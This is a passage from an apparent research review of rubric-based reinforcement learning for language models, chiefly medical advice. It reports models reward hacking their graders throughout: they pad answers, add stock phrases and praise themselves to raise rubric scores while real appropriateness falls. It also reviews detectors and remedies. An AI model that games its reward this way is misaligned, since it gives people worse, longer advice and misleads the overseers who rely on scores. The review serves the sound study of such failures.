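Here $\omega(u)$ is the influence of the answer that the reward places at $u$. The average is also the trained model's chance of beating the starting model. The exponential gives the most influence to answers that the reward ranks highly. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer at the top counts 148 times as much as one in the middle. The table applies the formula to rewards that reverse part of the ranking.

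| Part of the ranking that the reward reverses | Chance of beating the starting model, $\beta=0.1$ | Same, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bottom half | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Reversing the order of the bottom half of answers has almost no effect, while reversing the top half removes most of the benefit of training. This supports the claim that errors at the top matter most. But confusing excellent answers with very good ones isn't enough to explain the blind comparisons in medicine. If only the order of the top tenth is wrong, even a heavily trained model still gives answers better than 90 per cent of the starting model's. For the trained model to lose most of the decided comparisons, as it did in the ByteDance study, the reward must be highest for answers that are worse than the starting model's typical ones.

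The theory also assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers must get the same score. Rubric scores break this assumption when padding earns points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) instead models the reward as true quality plus an error. Very large errors can then produce a high reward with almost no gain in quality, even with a drift penalty. A rubric score between 0 and 1 limits the size of the error, but the paper's reassuring result for small errors also requires them to be independent of quality. Independence is doubtful if the sentences that earn extra points also make the referral harder to notice.

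Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics are less accurate when comparing strong answers. They measured how often the answer with the higher rubric score was also the one GPT-4.1 judged better. GPT-4.1 had also written the rubrics. Agreement was 66.2 per cent for pairs from a weaker model and 40.3 per cent for pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure partly reflects rubrics that gave two good answers the same score. After GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of strong answers, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2 per cent. Using a more diverse set of strong answers gave slightly lower agreement, 47.9 per cent, but better training results in health, so higher agreement on these pairs doesn't always mean better training results.

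The two theories are compatible. Tail theory is about which errors do the most damage, and compensation is one way those errors arise. With thirty criteria, an answer that misses the referral may still score highest in a batch, ahead of one that makes the referral, because it collects five extra minor points.

However, they point to different remedies. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20. The refined rubric separated them, 25 to 22 out of 27, by rewarding urgent imaging (2 points) and a mention of other nerves that the clot may affect (1 point). Urgent imaging is an important clinical step, but a model can earn the other point just by mentioning the nerves. Finer criteria can thus improve the ranking of today's best answers and still give a model more easy points to collect later. Zhang and colleagues kept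 the weighted average to study the rubrics alone, and acknowledge it isn't the best way to combine criteria.

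## Training experiments that change only how criteria are combined

Editing finished answers shows what a reward favours, but not how a model trained on that reward will behave. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore also reports training runs that change only how the verdicts are combined, keeping the same questions, criteria and optimiser. Other runs keep the weighted sum and change something else, such as the weights or answer length. If the weighted sum is the main problem, replacing it should help and the other changes should not.

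### Two medical scores that move in opposite directions

The ByteDance researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each with three random seeds, and used Doubao-mini as the training grader. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the test answers, so a trained model could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the training grader.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each medical model on HealthBench for coverage, using the question-specific criteria, and for appropriateness, using the held-out consensus criteria. Papers on rubric-based training usually report the coverage score. The consensus set has 3,671 conversations, each with at least one positive consensus criterion, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The main comparisons use the 3,140 conversations for which every model has a complete set of marks.

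When the 4B model was trained with the ordinary sum as the reward, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The same grader model scored both coverage and appropriateness, so a difference between graders can't explain why one rose and the other fell.

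The 4B model's appropriateness score also fell with two other evaluators, from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna but only from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite. The smaller drop is consistent with Doubao-lite's leniency towards the trained model's answers.

To see when appropriateness declined, the researchers retrained the 4B models and tested a checkpoint every 50 steps on 300 of the consensus conversations. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so about 62 per cent of the loss came in the first sixth of training. In the Scale AI run with a weak grader, the reference panel's rubric score was still rising at step 200. If the two models behave alike, a team that stops training when a stronger grader's rubric score peaks will stop long after most of the loss in appropriateness has occurred.

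One conversation in the test set is a single message, "My baby has a fever." Whether this is an emergency depends on facts the parent hasn't given, such as the baby's age. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral on which most physicians chose the same category: 139 emergencies, 180 that might be emergencies depending on further facts, and 134 that are not. In the uncertain cases, HealthBench accepts an answer that asks for the missing facts or one that explains what to do in each relevant scenario.

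That is one of the two consensus criteria for the feverish baby. The other requires suitable urgency without alarm, and a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The model trained on the sum wrote 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both criteria as unmet. A model trained with ProRubric, the researchers' alternative, wrote 5,277 characters and met both. Because the second criterion mentions wordiness, appropriateness partly measures brevity, and length is an obvious alternative explanation for the decline.

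### The same criteria, combined differently

For the grouped runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro first sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. The training grader then read the original criteria in each group and awarded the group's points only if the answer met all of them. In a separate set of runs, the grader read all the rubric's criteria together and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which is the implicit aggregation method of Gunjal and colleagues.

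ProRubric starts from the same kind of groups, which the researchers call dimensions, but rewrites each one and adds a failure clause. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | The answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
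| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless explanations |
| Expected examinations | 36 | omits CT scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

ProRubric still adds the dimension scores together, so an answer that fails the first dimension and meets the other three earns 174 of the 233 points, or 75 per cent, although it may have told an injured person that there is no hurry. ProRubric stops hydration reminders from making up for a missing referral within one dimension, but a good list of causes in another dimension can still make up for a missed emergency.

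The table gives the 4B results, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
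| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum, or about a third. The overall rating and ProRubric each recover about 38 per cent. None of these rewards reduces coverage. Results vary between seeds, but the worst grouped run (31.9) scores higher than the best run with the sum (28.4). At 8B the order is similar, with 29.5 for the sum, about 41 for the grouped criteria, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the overall rating.

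The grouped runs didn't change the wording of the criteria, so the way criteria are combined matters. Exactly what helped is less clear. A strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem necessary, because ProRubric works about as well when the grader can give a dimension partial credit, and the researchers don't claim that strictness is better. They point out that none of their alternatives has the grader score each criterion separately and then add up the scores.

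The grouped rule also may not have been strict in practice, because the grader gives a single verdict on each group and no program checks that every criterion in it holds. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it, and a group of eight criteria is a very large compound criterion. When Lv and colleagues calculated a strict rule from separate marks for each criterion, the HealthBench score fell slightly below that of the plain sum. They measured coverage, not appropriateness, so the two results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest that some of the benefit comes from having the grader consider related points at the same time.

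The overall rating and ProRubric also change more than how criteria are combined, since both can penalize faults that no criterion mentions, such as the needless test in the edited answers. Removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowers the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds, and the researchers removed only sentences with recognizable failure wording. The grouped runs best isolate the effect of combining criteria differently, and they show the smallest gain of the three main alternatives.

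Lv and colleagues measured more directly how much wording contributes. Their method reduces credit when a prerequisite is missing. As a control, they wrote the dependencies between criteria into the criteria themselves and kept the plain sum. Across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, the average score was 66.5 for the original criteria with a sum, 70.2 for the reworded criteria with a sum, and 73.3 for the original criteria with their method. Rewording alone achieved just over half of their method's gain.

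More than 60 per cent of the lost appropriateness remains under every alternative in the table. The ByteDance researchers attribute this to the remaining sum between dimensions, which still rewards added material. That is hard to reconcile with their own single-dimension runs, which have no such sum. Appropriateness still reaches only 36.9 in those runs, and the answers run to 9,600 characters. The learning signal was weaker there, because every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches. This problem affects the overall rating less, since it has ten levels, but appropriateness reaches only 36.7 with it. Something besides summing must be lengthening the answers and lowering their appropriateness. A grader that favours fuller answers or a rubric with no criterion against padding could do this.

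### Shorter answers, new weights and a penalty for drifting

To test whether answer length caused the low appropriateness scores, the researchers kept the ordinary sum but halved the maximum length from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens. The answers became 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1, and coverage fell to 30.4. ProRubric's answers were much longer and scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness, so length alone doesn't determine that score.

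The test doesn't entirely rule out length as a cause. The shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. Among the medical reinforcement-learning runs at this size, appropriateness stayed at 48 or above only when answers averaged less than 5,000 characters. If a model learns to collect points in 6,800 characters, the referral may be about as hard to find as in an answer of 11,700.

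Changing the weights helped even less. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that call for needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the ordinary sum, and the answers grew to 12,400 characters. But only 13.5 per cent of the criteria were critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have given the critical ones about 38 per cent of the positive weight, so a model could still earn most of its points from other criteria. Much larger weights might work better, but they would also make the reward depend heavily on how accurately the grader judges a few criteria.

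Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training then aims to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $R$ is the rubric reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It penalizes good and bad changes alike.

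| $\beta$ | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | Sum: length | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

With the ordinary sum, small penalties remove most of the gain in coverage and hardly improve appropriateness. The largest penalty restores most of the appropriateness but leaves coverage only 1.8 points above the starting model's. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning.

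ProRubric with $\beta=0.01$ is a partial exception. It gains 3.9 points of coverage over the starting model and loses 6.1 of appropriateness, compared with a loss of 28.1 under the ordinary sum. The penalty's apparent usefulness also depends on the evaluator. GPT-5.6-luna scored the sum with $\beta=0.01$ at 20.2 for appropriateness, nearly the same as ProRubric without a penalty (20.3) and well above the plain sum (14.4). These scores come from a single model of each kind.

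The researchers set thresholds for these runs in advance, requiring ProRubric to lead the sum by at least 10 points at $\beta=0.005$ and by at least 5 at $\beta=0.04$. It led by 11.1 and 4.3 points, so it met the first threshold and missed the second. They summarise the results as a lead of 10 to 20 points wherever the model still learns, and acknowledge that they limited the claim to those cases after seeing the results.

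### Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers

Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward and trains a model to reproduce given answers word for word, produced the best appropriateness score in the study. The researchers used 26,162 answers that Li and colleagues had released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six attempts by rubric. Fine-tuning raised the 4B model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 and the 8B model's from 62.5 to 75.6. The fine-tuned 4B model scored 35.1 on HealthBench, about level with ProRubric's 34.7.

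The fine-tuned model improved on both coverage and appropriateness, so a model can gain coverage without losing appropriateness. This weakens the researchers' explanation of why ProRubric stays below the starting model. They describe a trade-off, in which the starting model does well on appropriateness by giving conservative answers that miss most of the specific requirements.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on tests with fixed answers. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 59.5 on MedQA, which has medical exam questions, and from 41.1 to 36.0 on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. The 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score fell by 12 points, whereas training with either the ordinary sum or ProRubric raised it by about seven. Part of the gap may be because the same fine-tuned model served all four domains, while each reinforcement-learning model specialised in one.

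The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a similar loss. Fine-tuning a 31-billion-parameter model on medical consultations improved its HealthBench scores but lowered its accuracy on two benchmarks of medical knowledge and diagnosis, even though the training mix included multiple-choice questions. The report also cites *ConRub-Med*, in which reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered accuracy on one of those two benchmarks from 22.4 to 17.6.

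The comparison doesn't fully support the ByteDance researchers' conclusion, drawn from the fine-tuning result, that the rubric data do harm only as a summed reward. Fine-tuning uses the rubric only to choose among six finished answers, and even the highest-scoring of six will seldom exploit the rubric as thoroughly as a model does after 300 steps of training on it. The model also learns from answers it didn't write, so its improvement may reflect their quality more than the absence of a summed reward. The result does show that light selection by rubric score can be harmless, or even useful, with rubrics that do damage under heavy optimisation.

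### Adding one criterion about staying in scope

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute reward hacking to what rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mostly to summing the criterion scores. One of the ByteDance study's own experiments supports the first explanation. The researchers still summed the scores but added the same criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay within that scope and suit the person asking.

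| Reward | Appropriateness | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The added criterion improved the ordinary sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping, and coverage didn't fall (33.7, compared with 32.1). The paper claims that only changes in aggregation affect appropriateness. That holds for length, weights and weak drift penalties, but changing the rubric's content also affects appropriateness. ProRubric with the added criterion gains 17.1 points over the ordinary sum, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains, which would be expected if each corrects a mostly different fault.

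The comparison depends on the evaluator, though. When GPT-5.6-luna did the scoring, adding the criterion to the ordinary sum raised the score by 3.6 points, while grouping raised it by about 8. This suggests that leaving out a criterion matters less than how the criteria are combined.

The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' consensus criteria, so part of the improvement may be specific to this measure. The researchers leave the criterion out of ProRubric because of this overlap. But a rubric writer who wants answers to stay in scope has good reason to state that requirement, and the RubricHub rubrics evidently didn't do so effectively.

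The criterion's weight probably contributed to its effect. The researchers set it to the rubric's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric dimensions. For the car accident question, this is about 58 points, a fifth of the new total, compared with 10 for the criterion on urgent warning signs. Earlier, *Eat Your Precision* had added two general criteria, on necessity and correctness, to RubricHub's rubrics with little benefit. If those criteria had ordinary weights, a long answer could have outweighed them much more easily. General criteria aren't enough by themselves, however. A model that Gunjal and colleagues trained with the same generic list for every question did worse than models trained on question-specific rubrics.

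A closer look at the training grader's marks makes the improvement more puzzling. The researchers had it apply the scope criterion to edited versions of the starting model's answers:

| Version of the answer | Marked as failing the criterion (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 |
| Paraphrase with the same content | 56.3 |
| Key sentence removed | 57.1 |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5 |
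| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7 |

The grader's marks changed a lot when material was added but hardly at all when the key sentence was removed, though that sentence arguably matters more to whether an answer addresses the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failing marks and labelled 52.0 per cent of them unjustified for the original answers, and 67.3 per cent for answers changed only by adding detail.

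The researchers conclude that the criterion affects the length of answers, not their errors. Length can't be the full explanation, because training with the criterion shortened answers by only about 9 per cent, while halving the length limit shortened them by 42 per cent and gained almost nothing. Perhaps the criterion discourages the particular additions that physicians object to, whereas a length limit doesn't determine what the model cuts. A mark that is often wrong can still be useful in training if it is wrong less often about better answers than about worse ones.

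*ConRub-Med* is a separate case in which changing what the grader marks helped. Under its three-state marking, incorrect content on a criterion's topic loses points rather than just earning none. With the same rubrics, ordinary binary marking led to a higher training reward (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). *ConRub-Med* describes this as consistent with reward hacking, since under binary marking a long answer can collect points for many topics without losing any for unsupported claims.

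### Dialogue, science and writing

To compare domains without relying on physicians, the ByteDance researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to 200 questions in each domain on the same four general criteria as before, which cover focus, fit to the person asking, repetition and uncertainty. The table compares ProRubric's results with the changes under the summed reward, averaged over three seeds.

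| Domain | Starting model | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better than the sum in all four domains and with every seed. In dialogue, how the criteria were combined seems to explain nearly all of the decline. Grouping the original criteria brought the one model tested back to 45.9, slightly above its starting point, and the overall rating recovered 5.1 to 5.9 points in three runs.

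The results differ in science, where grouping the original criteria recovered 2.6 points in one run and the overall rating recovered between 0.5 and 3.2. Rewriting each criterion in ProRubric's style while keeping the sum recovered about 2. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites, recovered 7.5 on average and at least 5.0 with every seed. The researchers suggest that a grader can't handle several demanding derivations at once unless the rubric organises them better. Their science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, compared with 27 to 32 positive criteria in the other domains. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

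The scientific decline is also narrower than the medical one. On a smaller set of 100 questions, the share of answers that avoided repetition and unhelpful material fell by 35 to 36 points, which accounts for about 9 of the 12 to 13 points lost on that set. The loss would therefore be much smaller for a reader willing to skim.

In writing, a sum of criteria may be close enough to what readers want. The results of Fan and colleagues fit this. Their method keeps the sum but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, and the training benchmark on which it came out ahead tested writing. They define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, an assumption that the medical results contradict.

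### Where ProRubric falls short

ProRubric's medical answers are still about three times as long as the starting model's, and its appropriateness remains about 17 points lower at both model sizes. The two judges in the blind comparisons disagreed on whether its medical answers were better than the starting model's. ProRubric has a clearer advantage over the model trained on the ordinary sum. With both models limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric answer in 83 per cent of decided medical pairs and 79 per cent of decided science pairs.

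DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, so it may favour answers that match its own description of a good consultation. To check this, the researchers had Doubao-lite write the dimensions for one run. Appropriateness was 38.1, compared with 39.8 for the original dimensions with the same seed, so any advantage is probably small. The runs with grouped criteria and with an overall rating use no text by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and still show most of the improvement.

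Across seven benchmarks in the four domains, the 4B model averaged 46.9 with ProRubric and 45.6 with the ordinary sum, a difference of 1.3 points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 2.4). ProRubric scored lower on ResearchQA, at 61.1 against 62.9. Its answers there tend to summarise the main research methods and omit some rarer ones, which is a disadvantage when the user wants a complete list.

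## Trials of warning signals and other remedies

Regrouping the criteria recovers only part of the lost quality, so it would help to know during training when answers stop improving. Having three stronger models regrade answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that takes less compute because it needs no grader.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

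The gap measures how much less likely the model finds rubric-guided answers when it no longer sees the rubric. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\log \pi(o_{ij}\mid x_i)-\log \pi(o_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)}{|o_{ij}|}$$

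Here $x_i$ is a question, $C_i$ is its rubric, and $o_{ij}$ is one of the $K=10$ answers, which is $|o_{ij}|$ tokens long. $N$ is the number of questions, and $\pi$ is the probability under the current model.

Suppose the model sees the rubric for the feverish child and writes an answer that opens with the urgent referral. The answer's average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26 per cent less likely without the rubric. If training later brings the gap to −0.1, the model has come closer to writing such answers without seeing the rubric.

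In the four main Scale AI runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated, so the turning points are a better test. With the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training and then stalled or widened again. With the strong grader, it kept closing to the end. In every run, the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero was within 100 steps of the checkpoint the panel scored highest. The training grader's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run.

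The signal also worked for larger models trained with the weak grader on medical questions. It coincided with the panel's best checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and came 75 steps too early for the 32-billion model. Stopping at the signal would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 per cent below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping when the training grader's score peaked. The gain in quality is small, but stopping the 7-billion run at step 250 instead of 475 would have saved nearly half the computation.

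The gap could mislead if it closed because the rubric-guided answers got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both weak-grader runs and found that the panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the starting model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the weak-grader run reached without the rubric.

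However, the signal can miss reward hacking because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop. Yet the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the starting model's answers to that run's final ones. If a rubric has no criterion against padding or invented details, a model can come closer to rubric-guided answers while padding and inventing more.

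Finding such omissions requires looking at the rubric itself. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues argue that training results alone offer no principled way to diagnose a rubric's faults, which they sort into eight kinds.

### Planting a known bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a grader's biases the model will find, or when. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly from Tsinghua University, therefore introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the bias. One grader marks each answer against the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second grader checks only for a particular habit, such as praising one's own answer, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the habit is present. The model trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

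Qwen3-4B was trained on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four biases planted in each run. The model learned the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which it learned each bias and the trained model's score on a related benchmark, HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench for the others. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench.

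| Questions | Rewarded habit | Step when it took hold | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | | | 47.4 |
| Medical | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | A stock phrase ("feel free") | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical | A fixed format | Not learned | | |
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | A favoured word ("empower") | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
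| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Warm closing remarks | Not learned | | |

The odds ratio compares how common a habit was among good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the habit was rarer among good answers. Within each set of questions, the model learned habits with higher ratios earlier, presumably because it picked them up along with whatever made the answers good. This pattern is suggestive at most, because each set had only three learned habits.

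A habit can spread quickly once the model starts using it. On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring answers with the stock phrase rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, so a team that checks its model every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. The fixed format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66 per cent of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other habits.

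Models learned self-praise last in both sets, and it did the most damage. The medical model that learned it ended 6.7 points below the starting model, while those that learned the stock phrase or the closing remarks ended slightly above it. A general check could easily have missed these other two biases. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers in pairs, the models that learned them scored 10.5 and 10.7, compared with 10.6 for the model trained without a planted bias.

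The researchers date a habit from the point when enough answers earn the bonus and enough of the top-scoring answers show the habit. Neither condition involves the clean score, so the dates show when a habit spread rather than when quality began to decline. The clean score is also an imperfect measure of quality because a language model assigns it using the same rubric, although two of the researchers checked a sample and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding that the rubric fails to penalize wouldn't lower the clean score either, so CHERRL reproduces faults in the grader but not gaps in the rubric.

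### Finding the habit in the training log

The researchers know when each habit spread, so they can test detectors. Their own detector is a language-model agent that can read the log and run analyses on it. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones and proposes what may have changed, then counts how often the suspected habit occurs at steps in between to narrow down when it began.

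The better version of the agent found all six habits. On HealthBench, it estimated that the three habits began at steps 75, 86 and 454, compared with reference values of 68, 91 and 460. Its estimates were off by 4 and 16 steps for two of the instruction-following habits, and by 82 for the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to date. Each run cost about five cents. General coding agents based on Claude models also found all six habits, but with larger total errors.

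A simpler monitor, which judged 16 training steps one at a time, missed all three medical habits, even when it was shown the scores. An answer that ends "feel free to ask" looks harmless by itself, and only the growing frequency of the phrase is suspicious.

The agent dated the hacking more precisely than it diagnosed it. It labelled the stock-phrase run "length inflation", even though it cited the phrase as evidence, and it described the closing remarks as padding. A team that penalized length on this advice might leave the rewarded phrase in place. The researchers report no test of the detectors on runs without hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The planted habits can be detected by counting features of the text, unlike an error such as a wrong drug dose.

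Teams can also test a grader before training. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding off-topic text. A grader that barely lowers the score of the damaged answers is a poor choice for training.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues try to make tricks less profitable by changing the target at every step. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria when it calculates the reward, always keeping at least three:

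$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. The same selection of criteria applies to all sixteen answers to a question and changes the next time the question comes up. A template that satisfies "well organized" earns nothing for doing so when that criterion is left out.

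Averaged over many selections, leaving out criteria shrinks the score differences between answers without changing their direction, and GRPO largely cancels the shrinkage when it rescales each group. Any benefit therefore has to come from the added noise. If each criterion is left out independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

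where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead of their group, one through a single 6-point criterion and the other through six 1-point criteria. To keep the numbers simple, let $\delta_k$ be 1 for each of these criteria. With half the criteria left out, the first lead has a standard deviation of 3 points and the second only 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise slows down tricks aimed at a single criterion more than broad improvements, though they treat this as motivation and not as an established mechanism.

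The same arithmetic could cause problems with medical answers. The first answer might be the only one that urges the parent to seek immediate care, while the second might score higher because of six minor reminders. The noise would then obscure the more important difference.

The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on difficult HealthBench conversations and on ResearchQA, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the best single checkpoint of ordinary training.

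| Model size and subject | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out | Best checkpoint, all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

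Leaving out criteria helped late in training in nearly every comparison, with the largest benefit in science. It slowed the decline in scores but did not prevent it. With half the criteria left out, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. In every row, the best checkpoint of ordinary training scored higher than the late average with criteria left out. A team that knew when to stop would therefore have gained more by stopping then than by leaving out criteria, especially in science.

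The medical gains may be partly due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria left out, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as ordinary training.

That second run also affects the case for a refinement called Block Dropout, which leaves out similarly worded criteria together. The reasoning is sound. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time, so a trick aimed at that requirement nearly always earns something. Leaving them out as a block raises the chance that all three disappear to 50 per cent. Block Dropout scored higher than the basic method in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest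 gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, comes from comparing a block run at 25.9 with the weaker basic run at 23.1. In the earlier pair of runs, the basic method scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Leaving out a block can also remove a rubric's only protection against padding. In the rubric about a common elbow injury in children, the two criteria that ask for a brief answer without unrelated details form one block. When that block is left out, nothing in the reward at that step favours brevity.

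Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. In medicine, its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and the training grader gave more false credit. Their version omitted the original's smoothing over time and balancing between categories of criteria, so the result may not apply to the published method.

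All these results are rubric scores, though the rubrics differed from those used in training and the grader was stronger. They show that Rubric Dropout reduces exploitation of a weak grader. Yang and colleagues didn't count false claims or have judges compare the answers without a rubric. However, the science answers from late in training were more varied with Rubric Dropout than with ordinary training.

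### Adding, revising and linking criteria

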